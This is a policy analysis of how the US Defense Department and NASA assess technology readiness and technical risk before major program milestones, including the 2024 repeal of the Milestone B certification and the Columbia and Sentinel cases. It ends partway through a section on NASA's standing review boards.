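The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025) traces the 2024 change to section 801 of the House bill and section 803 of the Senate committee's bill. Each would have replaced several Milestone B requirements with factors to consider, with the stated aim of "streamlining". The final act adopted the House version and added the Senate's language on cost estimates, including the cost assessment director's concurrence. The Milestone A change came only from the Senate committee.

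The sponsors argued more broadly that the Pentagon buys weapons too slowly. The House Armed Services Committee's *Reforming Acquisition to Deliver for Our Warfighters*, which makes the case for the fiscal 2026 reforms, calls the acquisition system "too slow, rigid, and bureaucratic". The committee argues that a new capability can take more than a decade to reach the field, by which time the threat has changed and the technology is out of date.

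Public criticism of section 807 is harder to find. The Congressional Research Service reports the section's aim of streamlining and mentions no objection to it. One reason may be the way the act passed. In a separate paper on the act's progress, also headed *FY2025 NDAA*, the Congressional Research Service explains that committee leaders negotiated the final text without a formal conference and released it on December 7, 2024. The House voted four days later. The act passed by 281 to 140 in the House and 85 to 14 in the Senate, according to the Social Security Administration's *The President Signs H.R. 5009* (2025), but members were voting on a whole year's defense policy, so their votes are almost no evidence of what they thought of the technology test.

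The department must still carry out the risk assessment, so the repeal doesn't save the time a review takes, and the argument about speed is weaker than it appears. The repeal mostly saves the time a program would have spent getting its technology from TRL 5 to TRL 6, or obtaining a waiver. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how risky the technology is.

The best argument for the repeal is that the rule could make a program spend more to prevent a problem than the problem was expected to cost. Suppose another year of work on the radar module would cost $100 million and settle the heat problem, while finding the problem during full development would require a $400 million redesign. If the chance of a problem is 10%, going ahead has an expected cost of $40 million, so a rule that forces the program to wait wastes $60 million. The old waiver would not have applied, because it covered only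 critical national security objectives.

When the chance of a problem is 40%, the expected cost of going ahead is $160 million, which is $60 million more than the cost of waiting. A well-informed official would wait without being told to. But an official who has absorbed the program's optimism and believes the chance is 20% expects going ahead to cost $80 million, less than the $100 million for waiting. Without the old rule to stop him, he approves the radar and loses $60 million on average.

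The main question is whether decision authorities judge technical risk well enough to be trusted with the choice. GAO's view that optimism is pervasive in acquisition programs is a reason to doubt it, though a decision authority is at least further from the program than its manager. Congress could also have kept the certification and widened the waiver to cover cases where the risk was small and the decision authority explained why in writing. That would have addressed the 10% case while keeping the rule for the 40% case.

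Dropping the 15-day technology summary is harder to justify than dropping the certification. Section 4272 already requires the department to identify the undemonstrated technologies, so sending that list to the defense committees would take almost no extra time. The decision authority could still approve the radar at TRL 5, but the committees would know about it.

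## The technology readiness assessment and its expert team

A technology readiness assessment can identify a technology as undemonstrated only if someone chose to examine it. In Department of Defense assessments, the program manager usually proposes which technologies to examine, and a small team of experts reviews the proposal and grades the technologies that remain. The department kept the program manager at some distance from the assessment in 2009, but put him in charge of it in 2011.

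The manuals that describe the process are mostly advice. The Department of Defense calls its 2023 guidebook a set of recommendations and best practices, though the laws and policies it cites are binding.

### The five steps

The department took its current process from GAO's 2020 guide. GAO spent seven years on it, consulted more than 180 experts and dealt with over 400 comments on a public draft. The process has five steps: plan the assessment, choose the critical technologies, assess them, write the report and use the findings.

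The plan states why the program needs an assessment, who will read it, how much time and money the team has, and what happens if its members disagree. A typical team has three to five experts with recent experience in the relevant fields. The patrol radar might need one specialist in antennas, one in cooling and one in flight testing. The program manager briefs them on the system and gives them examples and instructions for deciding whether a technology has worked in a relevant environment. It is odd for the program manager to give this guidance, because the radar dispute was about that question.

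After choosing the critical technologies, the experts agree with the program manager on what evidence would be enough for each level. If they had done this for the radar before the tests, they would have had to decide, before anyone knew which answer would help the program, whether 50 modules count as a subsystem and whether 55 °C is hot enough.

The experts then compare the evidence with the definitions, and there are three possible results:

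- The evidence is sufficient, and they assign a level.
- The evidence is incomplete, and they ask the program manager for more. This can happen several times.
- The test article or the test environment was too unlike the real thing to support any level. The department describes this as unusual.

The sceptical radar reviewer would probably ask for more evidence first, because the company could put the panel back in the heat chamber and run it at 70 °C.

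The report gives the level for each technology and the reasons for it, with page references to the supporting documents. The department wants a draft 30 days before the senior review board meets ahead of Milestone B. It also wants an update after the preliminary design review and the choice of contractor, since the winning design may contain different technologies from those the experts first saw.

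If a technology is immature, the program can write a technology maturation plan. For the radar, the plan would set out the heat tests, their cost and dates, and an "off-ramp", a point at which the program would switch from the new module to an older one. The department calls it unacceptable to assume that a technology found to be immature will mature by itself.

A grade also goes out of date. Experts generally consider it useful for one to six months, depending on how quickly the technology changes, so a program that postpones its milestone by a year should not rely on the old report.

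### GAO's four criteria

GAO judges an assessment by four criteria:

- It is credible if the assessors understood the system's requirements, its environment and its connections to other technologies.
- It is objective if it rests on trustworthy evidence and is free from bias.
- It is reliable if the assessors followed a disciplined process that others could repeat.
- It is useful if it reaches the people who need it in time and in enough detail for them to act.

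Brian Bothwell, a GAO official who worked on the guide, said in FedTech's *What Is Technology Readiness?* (2020) that an agency's process has to do well enough on all four, or GAO will find that it is not high-quality. This is strict, but strength in one area often can't make up for weakness in another. For example, a fair report on the radar doesn't help the decision authority if it arrives a week after the decision.

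Six of the eight practices that GAO lists under credibility concern the choice of critical technologies. For example, the team should choose them early, consider whether they might interfere with neighboring systems, and define each one at a level that engineers can test, which is narrower than "the radar" but probably broader than a single transistor.

The four criteria cover only how assessors reached a grade. A team could meet all of them and still grade the radar incorrectly because nobody had yet discovered how it would fail.

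### Who held each step in 2009 and in 2023

The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Deskbook* (2009) assigned the assessment to an independent review team. The military service's science and technology executive, a senior research official, directed the work and nominated the experts, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office oversaw it. In 2011 the department made the program manager responsible for conducting the assessment, with help from independent experts. The 2023 guidebook replaced the 2009 and 2011 manuals but kept the program manager in the central role.

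| Task | 2009 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the experts | The science and technology executive nominates them, and the research and engineering office must agree | The program manager assigns them and informs the research and engineering office |
| Instructing the experts | The science and technology executive | The program manager |
| Proposing critical technologies | The program manager, though the team may look beyond his list | The program manager, though the team may recommend changes |
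| Settling the list | The research and engineering office | The program manager's superiors, after advice from the team and the research and engineering office |
| Reporting the findings | The review team writes its findings or oversees the writing | The program manager prepares a report that includes the experts' findings |
| Recording disagreement with the experts | The science and technology executive, in a covering memorandum | The program manager, in a covering memorandum |
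| Checking the result | The research and engineering office can request a revision or run its own assessment | The research and engineering office advises the decision authority on the basis of the report |

The 2009 arrangement was not fully independent either. The program manager paid for the assessment, supplied most of the evidence and wrote the description of the program. By IEEE's standards, the team had a good deal of managerial independence but no financial independence. However, the department told the team to do more than confirm a level the program had already worked out, and it let the research and engineering office start the assessment again if the result looked wrong.

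The research and engineering office lost the most authority under the 2023 arrangement. It can comment on the plan and recommend additions to the list, and if it can't settle a disagreement with the service, the service's acquisition executive must take the matter to the decision authority. But the office no longer makes the final decision on the list, and the 2023 description of its duties doesn't mention doing its own assessment. Its advice to the decision authority is therefore independent mainly because someone outside the program has read the program's report.

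The guidebook is inconsistent about who writes that report. In the list of duties, the program manager prepares it and includes the experts' material. In the account of the five steps, the team's leader drafts it, the program manager checks the facts and writes a response, and the leader makes corrections with the team's agreement and logs them. The two accounts probably differ because the department combined its own older list of duties with GAO's process.

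The difference matters because a program manager who writes the report can put the missing 70 °C test in an appendix without changing the experts' words. The 2011 guidance at least required him to include the experts' comments unaltered, but the 2023 list of duties drops that requirement. GAO's version is better because a program manager who disagrees with the experts can explain why in his response, and the decision authority can read both.

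### The February 2025 edition

The department issued a newer edition in February 2025. According to a summary on AFACPO, a website that carries the Air Force's acquisition process model, it covers assessment methods, roles, the identification of critical technologies and plans for maturing them. The 2023 guidebook covers the same subjects, so nothing in the summary suggests that the department reorganized the process. MITRE's *The Transition Maturity Framework (TMaF) Quick Start Guide* (2026) links to the 2025 edition for readiness levels.

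One part of the 2023 text was certainly out of date by the time the new edition appeared. It set out when the program manager should request a waiver of the Milestone B certification and had the research and engineering office recommend whether to grant it. Congress had repealed both the certification and the waiver two months earlier.

### Choosing what to grade

Program managers can use a set of questions from GAO to draw up the first list. Some are technical, such as whether the technology is new or modified, and whether it will have to work in an environment its designers did not intend. Others ask whether a poor understanding of the technology could significantly affect cost, schedule or performance. A technology belongs on the list if the answer to at least one question in each group is yes.

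Suppose the patrol radar's cooling system comes from a ship. The company lists the new module as a critical technology but leaves out the cooler, because similar coolers have worked at sea for years. The cooler belongs on the list under GAO's questions, because it will have to work behind an aircraft's skin, an environment it wasn't designed for, and a cooling problem could delay the whole program. The Department of Defense warns that program managers who know a technology from past successes may see no need to list it, even though a new use can cause unexpected failures.

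If the company has run the aircraft version of the cooler only as a rough assembly in a laboratory, the cooler is at TRL 4. The developer rates the module at TRL 6, while the sceptical reviewer rates it at TRL 5. Whichever of them is right, adding the cooler to the list of critical technologies makes the lowest rating on the list TRL 4. If the cooler is left off and the developer wins the argument, the report will show every critical technology at TRL 6.

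A missing technology is also harder to notice than a wrong grade. When the team gives the module TRL 6, the report has to describe the tests, and a careful reader can see that they stopped at 55 °C. If the report omits the cooler, the reader has nothing to check. The omission can also affect the budget, because no grade shows that the cooler is immature and prompts the program to plan its maturation. GAO's remedy is to have the team record which technologies it rejected and why, so a reader can at least disagree with the reasons.

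A list can also be too long. GAO's questions are broad enough that a cautious team could include almost every part of a modern aircraft, and the Department of Defense points out that too many entries divert resources from the technologies that need them most. But it sets no maximum, and omitting a technology that matters can cost far more than assessing one that doesn't. Suppose assessing the cooler costs $1 million, and finding a cooling problem before full development rather than during it saves $300 million. The assessment is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 300 chance of exposing a problem the program wouldn't otherwise find until full development. The chance is surely higher than that for a cooler moved from a ship to an aircraft, but probably not for the radar's power cable.

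### The Columbia-class submarine

The Columbia class will replace the Ohio-class submarines that carry US nuclear missiles. In its 2015 assessment, the Navy listed two critical technologies: a unit that removes carbon dioxide from the boat's air, and the stern area system. GAO's December 2017 report on the submarine identified several others:

- the integrated power system, which drives the submarine with an electric motor
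- the nuclear reactor, which has to last for the submarine's whole life without refueling
- the common missile compartment, which the United States developed with Britain
- the propulsor, which pushes the submarine through the water, and the related technologies at the stern

The submarine needed all of these to do its job, so the two lists gave very different impressions of how much could go wrong.

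In its defense, the Navy said it had followed the Pentagon's 2011 guidance, which treated a technology as critical if it might pose a major technological risk during development. The broader 2009 definition covered technologies the system needed that were either new or novel, as GAO's did, or in an area of major technological risk. The Department of Defense had added the phrase about risk in 2009 to end arguments over whether a problem was "technology" or just "engineering", and intended it to bring more technologies onto the list. The 2011 guidance instead made risk the test for listing any technology.

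The Navy could therefore fairly say that it had followed the rules. But the rule itself was nearly circular. Officials had to judge whether the reactor was risky to decide whether to assess it, and the assessment was supposed to help them make that judgment. A team confident in its reactor would leave it off the list, whether or not that confidence was justified. Novelty is a better test because people can usually agree on whether a technology is new, even if they disagree about whether it is risky.

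Later events support GAO only in part. In 2018 inspectors found defective welds in missile tubes made for the common missile compartment. In April 2024 the Navy announced that the first submarine would be 12 to 16 months late, blaming late deliveries of the bow section and the turbine generators, which supply the electric power system. Two of the areas on GAO's list therefore had problems. But bad welds and late deliveries are manufacturing problems, and an assessment of whether a technology works may not cover whether a factory can produce it. The experts could still have missed both problems even if the Navy had listed every technology GAO wanted.

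When the Navy asked for money, Congress and senior officials needed to know which of these technologies were still unproven, because they couldn't know which would cause trouble. That is the strongest case for GAO's list, and it doesn't depend on how the submarine turned out.

In its 2023 guidebook, the Department of Defense returned to a definition that includes any new or novel technology that the system depends on. It would be hard to leave the Columbia's reactor off a list based on that definition. But the guidebook keeps some of the 2011 approach. The program manager's superiors approve a list of critical technologies "that pose potential risk to program success", and the final report covers a similar list. A program could accept that its reactor is a critical technology and still leave it out of the report by deciding that it poses no such risk.

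### The case for letting the program lead

The program has the advantage of inside knowledge, and its manager can schedule a demonstration to produce the evidence the experts need. An outside team can also request a demonstration, but it first has to find out which one to request.

The later arrangement should also be faster because it requires fewer approvals. In 2009 the Department of Defense estimated that an assessment of a large program usually took a year or more, and the research and engineering office had to agree to the schedule, the experts and the list along the way. How much time the later arrangement saves is unclear, though, because the program manager's superiors must still approve the plan, the list and the report.

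A program manager also has to deal with the findings. He pays for the heat tests, decides whether to keep the older module in reserve and explains any delay. He is more likely to believe a poor grade and act on it if he took part in the assessment. The Department of Defense observes that some companies let the research team perform the assessment, with help from internal specialists, and then have other experts and business leaders review it. However, a program manager who fools himself about a technology risks public money rather than a company's own.

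The main argument against a program-led assessment is that the program manager can influence the result at many points without doing anything improper. The manager proposes the technologies, assigns the experts, explains what counts as a relevant environment, supplies the evidence and prepares the report. Each power has a check. For example, the experts can ask for more data, and the research and engineering office can suggest another technology. But the checks mostly depend on someone noticing that something is missing, and the program manager knows far better than anyone else what that might be.

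This argument is much weaker when nobody will use the grade to decide the program's future. GAO distinguishes the full assessments that inform a major decision from "knowledge-building" assessments, which a program carries out for its own benefit. A program manager who wants to know privately whether the radar module will overheat has good reason to want an honest answer, and he may need one several times a year. Some of the experts who advised GAO feared that the full set of practices would make such frequent checks too slow and expensive, and that program managers would stop doing them. It makes sense for the program to lead these knowledge-building assessments.

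For an assessment that will inform Milestone B, it is better for the program manager to propose the technologies and supply the evidence, for someone outside the program to settle the list, and for the experts to write their own findings. This would keep most of the benefit of the manager's knowledge and add little delay, since the research and engineering office already reviews the list. The manager could still take ownership of the risk, because even in 2009 the program manager remained responsible for maturing the technology before Milestone B. The office might know too little about radars and add the cooler by mistake, but that would waste only the cost of one assessment, while omitting a cooler that belongs on the list may force the program to redesign the radar.

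The department also recommends shorter, "tailored" assessments for programs outside the usual sequence of milestones. If a program plans to field a prototype within five years, for example, the experts should concentrate on whether any new technology can be ready in that time. A program that buys existing equipment may need no assessment, unless it plans to use the equipment in a new environment, for instance by sending a vehicle designed for the desert into the jungle.

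Most major defense acquisition programs no longer have to produce a readiness report, because a 2018 policy gave priority to independent technical risk assessments. The programs must still identify their critical technologies and document how mature they are, and the independent assessors may use those results. Assessors who start from the program's list without checking for omissions can repeat the company's mistake about the cooler.

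## The Pentagon's independent technical risk assessments

In an independent technical risk assessment, a team from outside a program estimates how likely the program is to miss its cost, schedule or performance goals for technical reasons, and how badly. The statute, 10 U.S.C. 4272, requires the team only to identify undemonstrated technologies and manufacturing processes, but in 2018 the Department of Defense told teams to consider the full range of technology, engineering and integration risk. A team examining the patrol radar would also ask whether the software will be late and whether the factory can make 1,000 good modules for each antenna.

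### From the first plan to the final report

Under DoDI 5000.88, its 2020 instruction on engineering, the Department of Defense aims to notify its research and engineering office of a milestone 18 months ahead, or nine months before the program invites bids if that is earlier. The assessment team's leader, who should be a government employee, begins planning 12 to 14 months before the milestone. Members can come from other Pentagon offices, the military services or research centers that work for the government.

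The leader's plan lists the technical problems most likely to hurt the program and matches experts to them. It also lists what the team will leave out and why. The program manager reviews the plan, but the official who will approve the report has to agree to any omission. The manager therefore has less control than he does over a readiness assessment, where he assigns the experts himself. He could argue for leaving out the radar's cooler, but someone outside his chain of command would have to agree.

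The team relies mostly on evidence the program already has. Members read documents, study models, sit in on design reviews, and visit the program office, the main contractor and sometimes important subcontractors. They won't normally put the radar panel in a heat chamber themselves, but they can report that nobody has tested it at 70 °C and ask the company's engineers why they stopped at 55 °C. Access can be slow. The Department of the Air Force has found that clearing assessors for a highly secret program takes about three months.

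If several companies are competing to build the radar, the assessment is hard to time. Findings that arrive after the contract award are too late to improve the request for proposals, but findings that arrive during the competition could influence who wins. In its 2020 execution guidance, the Department of Defense prefers teams to do most of the work without seeing the bids and then update the report for the winning design. The Air Force also encourages the team to comment on the draft request for proposals, and reports that this has helped programs. It probably has, but it also weakens what IEEE calls technical independence, because the assessors will later judge a program they helped shape.

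The team next writes a preliminary report and goes through it with the program manager, who can correct factual errors and start fixing problems. The approving official sees the report afterwards. This order lets a program manager who learns early that heat is a problem schedule another test before the decision, but it also lets him press for softer wording before anyone outside the program has read the original. The department's procedure doesn't require the written response from management that GAO recommends. Teams must archive their data and analysis, so a congressional committee could compare the final report with the evidence behind it.

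The final report must be approved at least 30 days before the decision. If the research and engineering office is the approver, it asks for the report 45 days ahead. The Department of Defense's *Policy Memorandum for Independent Technical Risk Assessments for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2018), issued that December, required the under secretary for research and engineering to inform the decision authority if a report was late and to finish it as soon as possible. The memo did not require the decision authority to wait, although the statute requires the assessment before the decision authority grants approval.

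DoDI 5000.88 partly fills two gaps that Congress left in the statute in 2024. It requires the decision authority to consider the assessment's results before approving a program, and it requires an assessment before Milestone A. But the department can change its own instruction without asking Congress.

### Eight areas and seven factors

The department expects every team to use the same grid, so that officials can compare programs. The current criteria are in the Department of Defense's *Defense Technical Risk Assessment Methodology (DTRAM)* (2023). The grid has eight areas:

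- mission capability
- technology
- system development and integration
- modular open systems approach, which means designing a system so that others can replace its parts through standard connections
- software
- security and cybersecurity
- manufacturing
- reliability, maintenance and long-term support

The team considers seven factors in each of eight areas, for 56 combinations. The table covers the technology area for the patrol radar and adds some invented findings to the earlier ones.

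| Factor | What the team judges | Finding on the radar |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and requirements | Whether the program has identified its critical technologies and the maturity each one needs | The cooler is missing from the list |
| Design and architecture | Whether the plan for maturing the technology is good enough | The plan has no test at 70 °C |
| Decision and control | Whether there are objective criteria and dates for switching to an alternative | The older module is in reserve, but nobody has set a date for switching |
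| Schedule | Whether the maturation work is realistic and in the program's schedule | Two months allowed for work that took six on the last radar |
| Resources | Whether there are enough skilled people, money and suppliers | One company makes the module, with no alternative |
| Evaluation | Whether the tests can show that the technology is mature | No test near an active jammer |
| Performance and quality | Whether each technology has reached the required maturity and is likely to mature fully | TRL 5 or 6, with a predicted range of about 149 to 151 km at 70 °C |

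A readiness level belongs mainly in the last row. The other rows help the team judge whether the program is likely to progress from its current level to a working radar. A program can have problems in several of those rows while its readiness level looks respectable.

The grid's weakness is that its criteria depend heavily on the word "sufficient". For instance, the results must be sufficient to evaluate the technology's performance, but the criteria don't specify how much testing that takes. The developer and the sceptical reviewer could disagree about "sufficient" just as they disagreed about "relevant". The department seems aware that a long list of criteria can encourage box-ticking. It warns that the grid is no substitute for critical thinking and tells teams not to send it to a program as a questionnaire.

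### How a finding becomes a risk rating

The team turns each serious finding into an "if–then" statement and rates it for likelihood and consequence. The Department of Defense's *Risk, Issue, and Opportunity (RIO) Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2023) has a five-point scale for each, shown here in shortened form.

| Level | Likelihood | Cost | Schedule | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
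| 5 | Over 80%, up to 99% | 10% or more above the baseline | Misses the program's official deadline | Fails a key requirement |
| 4 | Over 60%, up to 80% | 5% to under 10% above | Fielding more than six months late | Fails an important but lesser requirement |
| 3 | Over 40%, up to 60% | 1% to under 5% above | Other important events may slip | Misses lower-level requirements |
| 2 | Over 20%, up to 40% | Under 1% above | Some delay, but planned dates still met | Slightly reduced, but tolerable |
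| 1 | Over 1%, up to 20% | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

For the radar, the statement might be that if the module loses more than 12% of its power at 70 °C, the radar will not detect the target at 150 km. If the team puts the chance at 30%, the likelihood is level 2. A $400 million redesign would add 8% to a $5 billion development budget (level 4) and delay fielding by eight months (level 4). If 150 km is a key requirement, the performance consequence is level 5. The department uses the highest of the three consequence levels and assumes no further work to reduce the risk, so the overall consequence is level 5. The likelihood and consequence levels together determine the rating.

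| Likelihood | Consequence 1 | Consequence 2 | Consequence 3 | Consequence 4 | Consequence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Low | Moderate | High | High | High |
| 4 | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High | High |
| 3 | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| 2 | Low | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |

The radar's heat problem is rated a moderate risk, but the rating is coarse. An assessor who put its likelihood at 2% and one who put it at 38% would both call it moderate, while one who put it at 42% would call it high. A decision authority should ask for the probability estimate as well as the color rating.

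A TRL records what the developers have demonstrated, whereas a risk rating is a forecast. Suppose a different module gave the radar a predicted range of 200 km. Without a test at 70 °C, the sceptical reviewer would still assign TRL 5. But the module could lose about 68% of its power before the range fell below 150 km, so the chance of failure would be far smaller. Risk can also be high at a high TRL, for example if a module at TRL 7 comes from a factory that can't make enough of them. The Air Force cautions its teams that their risk ratings may not correlate directly with readiness levels.

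Forecasts are harder to check than grades. Anyone can compare a grade of TRL 5 with the test results, but one radar's success or failure shows very little about whether a 30% forecast was right. Across many programs, about half of the risks rated at likelihood 3 should occur if the ratings are accurate and nobody acts on the risks. The department archives its assessments partly to study risks across programs, so it could compare ratings with outcomes, as long as it accounted for the problems that program managers fixed.

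The department also suggests a way to compare risks in dollars. In one of its examples, a risk has a 40% chance of costing $36 million, an expected cost of $14.4 million. Prevention costs $2 million, so the department calculates a return of $12.4 million. This is right only if the $2 million removes the risk completely. If it halves the chance, the return is $5.2 million, which could change which risk the program tackles first.

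The final report still includes readiness levels. The Department of Defense's *Independent Technical Risk Assessment* (2020), a template for the detailed report, has a table for the TRL of each critical technology and a matrix of if–then risks. The template for the summary, the Department of Defense's *Independent Technical Risk Assessment Executive Summary and Final Report* (2020), includes a mandatory statement on whether the program has demonstrated all its critical technologies in a relevant environment. A decision authority needs to know both the readiness level and the risk, and can learn, for example, that a radar module is at TRL 5 and that the team considers the risk moderate.

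### Three routes to an approved report

The research and engineering office conducts and approves the assessment when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment is the decision authority. When a military service is the decision authority, the service conducts the assessment, and the under secretary for research and engineering can keep approval authority or delegate it to the service.

| Question | Office conducts and approves | Service conducts, office approves | Service conducts and approves |
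|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the team's leader? | The office's engineers | An organization that the service chooses | An organization that the service chooses |
| Who from the office takes part? | The office's engineers run the assessment | Advisers, and experts on request | Nobody has to |
| Who approves the report? | The under secretary for research and engineering | The under secretary for research and engineering | A technical official whom the service names |
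| Who is the most junior official above both the team's leader and the program manager? | Usually the Secretary of Defense or his deputy | Usually someone in the service | Usually someone in the service |

On every route, the team must meet the Pentagon's three-part definition of independence and must be given access to data and sites. The route doesn't determine who pays. The Air Force wants its teams to identify money for travel and experts before they start, but its guidebook doesn't specify whose budget the money should come from.

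When the office conducts the assessment, the team is most independent of the service that wants the radar. But the office can have its own interests. It has five criteria for keeping approval of a service's assessment: joint missions, poor past performance, importance to other agencies or foreign partners, special interest from Congress or elsewhere, and a significant contribution to the national defense strategy or to the office's own plans for modernizing technology. It makes sense for the office to look closely at programs that depend on technology it has promoted, but it may also want that technology to succeed.

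The office's approval adds an outside reader to an assessment the service ran. The office's advisers on the team are probably more valuable than its final approval, because they can ask about the missing cooler while there is still time to examine it.

The service-only route is the weakest. The official who approves the report must be outside the program's chain of command but can still work for the decision authority. In the Air Force, the headquarters engineering office that signs the report is on the staff of the assistant secretary for acquisition, who is normally the decision authority for the service's own major programs. The engineers who sign may be strict and honest, but their boss decides whether the program goes ahead. The Air Force also tells its teams that the assessment is not an audit and that they are independent eyes "to support the program manager". That attitude helps a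 team get candid answers from engineers, but it is less suited to telling the decision authority that the program isn't ready.

The military services gained responsibility for the assessments between 2018 and 2020. The Department of Defense's *Policy Memorandum for Independent Technical Risk Assessments for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (June 2018) had the research and engineering office conduct assessments unless the under secretary delegated one, case by case. Under a second memo that December, the under secretary named each team's leader but could delegate the work. By the end of 2020, the services were choosing the organizations that led their own assessments. Both 2018 memos also advised against team members whom the program had recently employed. The department's 2020 definition of independence doesn't mention this, but the Air Force kept the advice.

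This change probably made the work easier to manage, because each major program needs several assessments over its life and the services have far more engineers than one Pentagon office. A sensible compromise would let the office choose the leader of each service team, as it did under the December memo, and let the service supply most of the members.

### What happened to the readiness assessment

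In June 2018 the department kept the technology readiness assessment alongside the new risk assessment. In a December memo it reversed this, so that a program with a risk assessment would get no readiness assessment. DoDI 5000.88 canceled that memo, which it misdated to 2019. The instruction drops the readiness report but still requires the program to grade its own critical technologies.

Under the December memo, the outside team would have had to work out for itself whether anyone had demonstrated the radar module in a relevant environment. Under the instruction, the program grades the module first, and the team may start from that grade. This saves effort and ensures that someone keeps a record of the evidence, but the program's grade could influence the team's.

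The risk assessment is still less open to the program's influence than the readiness assessment it replaced, because the program manager neither assigns its experts nor prepares its report. But it may examine each technology in less depth, since its team has eight areas to cover, while a readiness team can spend all its time on a few technologies. The Air Force also recommends that the risk assessment report present only the top three to five risks, with the rest in appendices. If an unproven technology could cause the program to fail, the decision authority would do well to ask for a readiness report too, even though the policy doesn't require one.

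### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III nuclear missile. It passed Milestone B in September 2020, when the December 2018 memo still required an assessment of every major program before that milestone, so Sentinel should have had one. Two months later, DoDI 5000.88 loosened the rule for older programs. It lets the under secretary waive the assessment if a program passed Milestone A before October 2017, as Sentinel had.

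In July 2024 the department withdrew Sentinel's Milestone B approval. The estimated cost had reached about $141 billion, 81% more than in 2020. The department traced most of the growth to the launch facilities, the launch centers, and the conversion of Minuteman sites, not to the missile.

Sentinel is a good argument for assessing more than technology. The missile's technologies could all have had perfect readiness levels and this problem could still have gone unnoticed. A risk assessment is much more likely to find it, because the grid covers whether requirements are stable, whether the schedule matches experience on similar systems, and whether the program has the resources it needs.

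The Sentinel case is much weaker evidence about how well assessors perform, since that depends on what they told the decision authority in 2020. The department's policy documents don't record whether a team assessed Sentinel, what it warned of, or how many assessments have been completed. The report templates carry a "for official use only" marking where it applies, and teams archive their evidence for Congress, not the public. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a failed program went ahead because its assessors missed the problem or because officials accepted the risk.

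### Changes in 2025 and 2026

When the department changed its name in September 2025, the title of its research and engineering head became Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. In January 2026 the office's web page, *DTE&A Resources for Program Officers*, still described the same three routes and listed DoDI 5000.88 and the 2020 guidance. In July 2026 the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the department's buyers, still listed the assessment in *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* as one of a major program's reviews.

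These pages show that the department had not publicly withdrawn the policy, but they are weak evidence that anyone had reviewed it. The January page described a Milestone B summary report to Congress that the December 2024 act had already replaced. DAU's *Independent Technical Risk Assessment (ITRA)* still cited the statute by its old number, 2448b, in April 2026.

The best-known staff cut came in May 2025, when the Secretary of Defense ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. That office oversees tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions. It does not run technical risk assessments, but risk assessment teams use existing test reports, so less independent testing would leave them with less evidence, especially before full-rate production.

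Cuts to the research and engineering office itself would have a more direct effect. The under secretary decides which service assessments to approve, so if he had too few engineers, he could leave more assessments to the services without changing the statute or DoDI 5000.88. The department could still report that every major program had an independent assessment, even though more programs had received the weakest kind.

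## NASA's standing review boards

NASA normally has one panel follow a space project from its early requirements until shortly before launch. This standing review board usually has 12 to 16 participants. It examines cost, schedule and management as well as technology. It advises the officials who decide whether the project may continue, but it can't give the project orders.

NASA introduced the single standing review board in 2007. Until then, several boards reviewed the same project, and their members at times outnumbered the project team, according to NASA's digest of the new rules for Goddard staff. The program management rules (NPR 7120.5) now specify which reviews need a board, and the systems engineering rules (NPR 7123.1) specify how mature the design should be at each one. NASA's *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023) explains how to run a board. Most of it is advice, but its conflict-of-interest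 procedures are binding.

Some details may have changed recently. NASA (2024) reissued the program management rules as an interim directive due to expire on December 9, 2025, and the agency promised a new edition of the handbook by March 27, 2026.

### Who proposes the readiness level

The project normally proposes the TRL of its own technologies, and the board judges whether the project is as mature as it should be. Suppose NASA wants to put a version of the patrol radar on an Earth-observing satellite that will cost $800 million over its life. The new module now has to shed its heat in a vacuum. The project expects temperatures of up to 70 °C in orbit. It has run a panel of 50 modules in a vacuum chamber at up to 55 °C, and it proposes TRL 6.

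The board rates the project's whole technical approach green, yellow or red and explains why. It doesn't have to assign a TRL of its own. In the handbook's sample ratings, a project is green if its design has adequate technical margins, yellow if "technical readiness is a concern", and red if the technology is unlikely to mature within the planned schedule. A color reveals less about the radar module than a TRL would, because a yellow rating could also mean that the satellite is slightly too heavy. The Decision Authority therefore needs to read the board's reasons.

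NASA took years to settle its guidance on assigning technology readiness levels. An agency-wide study in 2014 produced numerous findings, which NASA planned to collect in a handbook. GAO reported in 2019 that the agency was still planning to clarify its guidance, according to a NASA chronology (2023). The best-practices guide by Frerking, Kline and colleagues came out in 2020.

NASA can also assess many technologies together. *Technology Readiness Level Assessment Process as Applied to NASA Earth Science Missions*, by Leete, Romero and colleagues, describes assessments of fourteen science instruments within the agency. Comparing instruments should make it easier to notice when one project assigns TRL 6 to a level of maturity that another would rate TRL 5.

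### Who convenes the board and chooses its members

Up to five senior officials convene a board:

- the Decision Authority
- the head of the mission directorate, the NASA division that sponsors the project
- the director of the NASA center that hosts it
- the chief engineer
- the chief financial officer

These convening authorities approve the board's terms of reference, its chair and its members. The chief engineer and chief financial officer take part in the discussions but don't have to sign anything.

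The first two roles often belong to the same person. NASA's associate administrator decides on programs and on the largest or most important projects (Category 1), and can delegate the Category 1 decisions to the head of the mission directorate. The head of the directorate decides on all other projects. An $800 million satellite would probably be in Category 2, so the head of the directorate that wants the radar would help choose the board, receive its advice and decide whether to go ahead.

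Any convening authority can nominate a chair, who must come from outside the center building the satellite. If the authorities can't agree on a chair, the Decision Authority picks one. The directorate also assigns or approves a review manager, who organizes the board's work. The chair and review manager then work with the project manager and the directorate's representative to draw up a list of members.

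A NASA project manager has less control over the standing review board than a Pentagon program manager has over a readiness assessment, but can still comment on the choice of reviewers. A manager who knows which cooling specialists are strict can suggest others and give reasons that sound sensible.

The board also lacks financial independence in IEEE's sense, because the directorate works out the budget for each major review with the centers and the chief financial officer's office.

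### Outside the advocacy chain

NASA wants board members from outside a project's advocacy chain, the people who sponsor and manage the project. The handbook's rule on "positional" conflicts of interest therefore bars a civil servant from serving if her supervisors are in the chain of command for decisions about the project.

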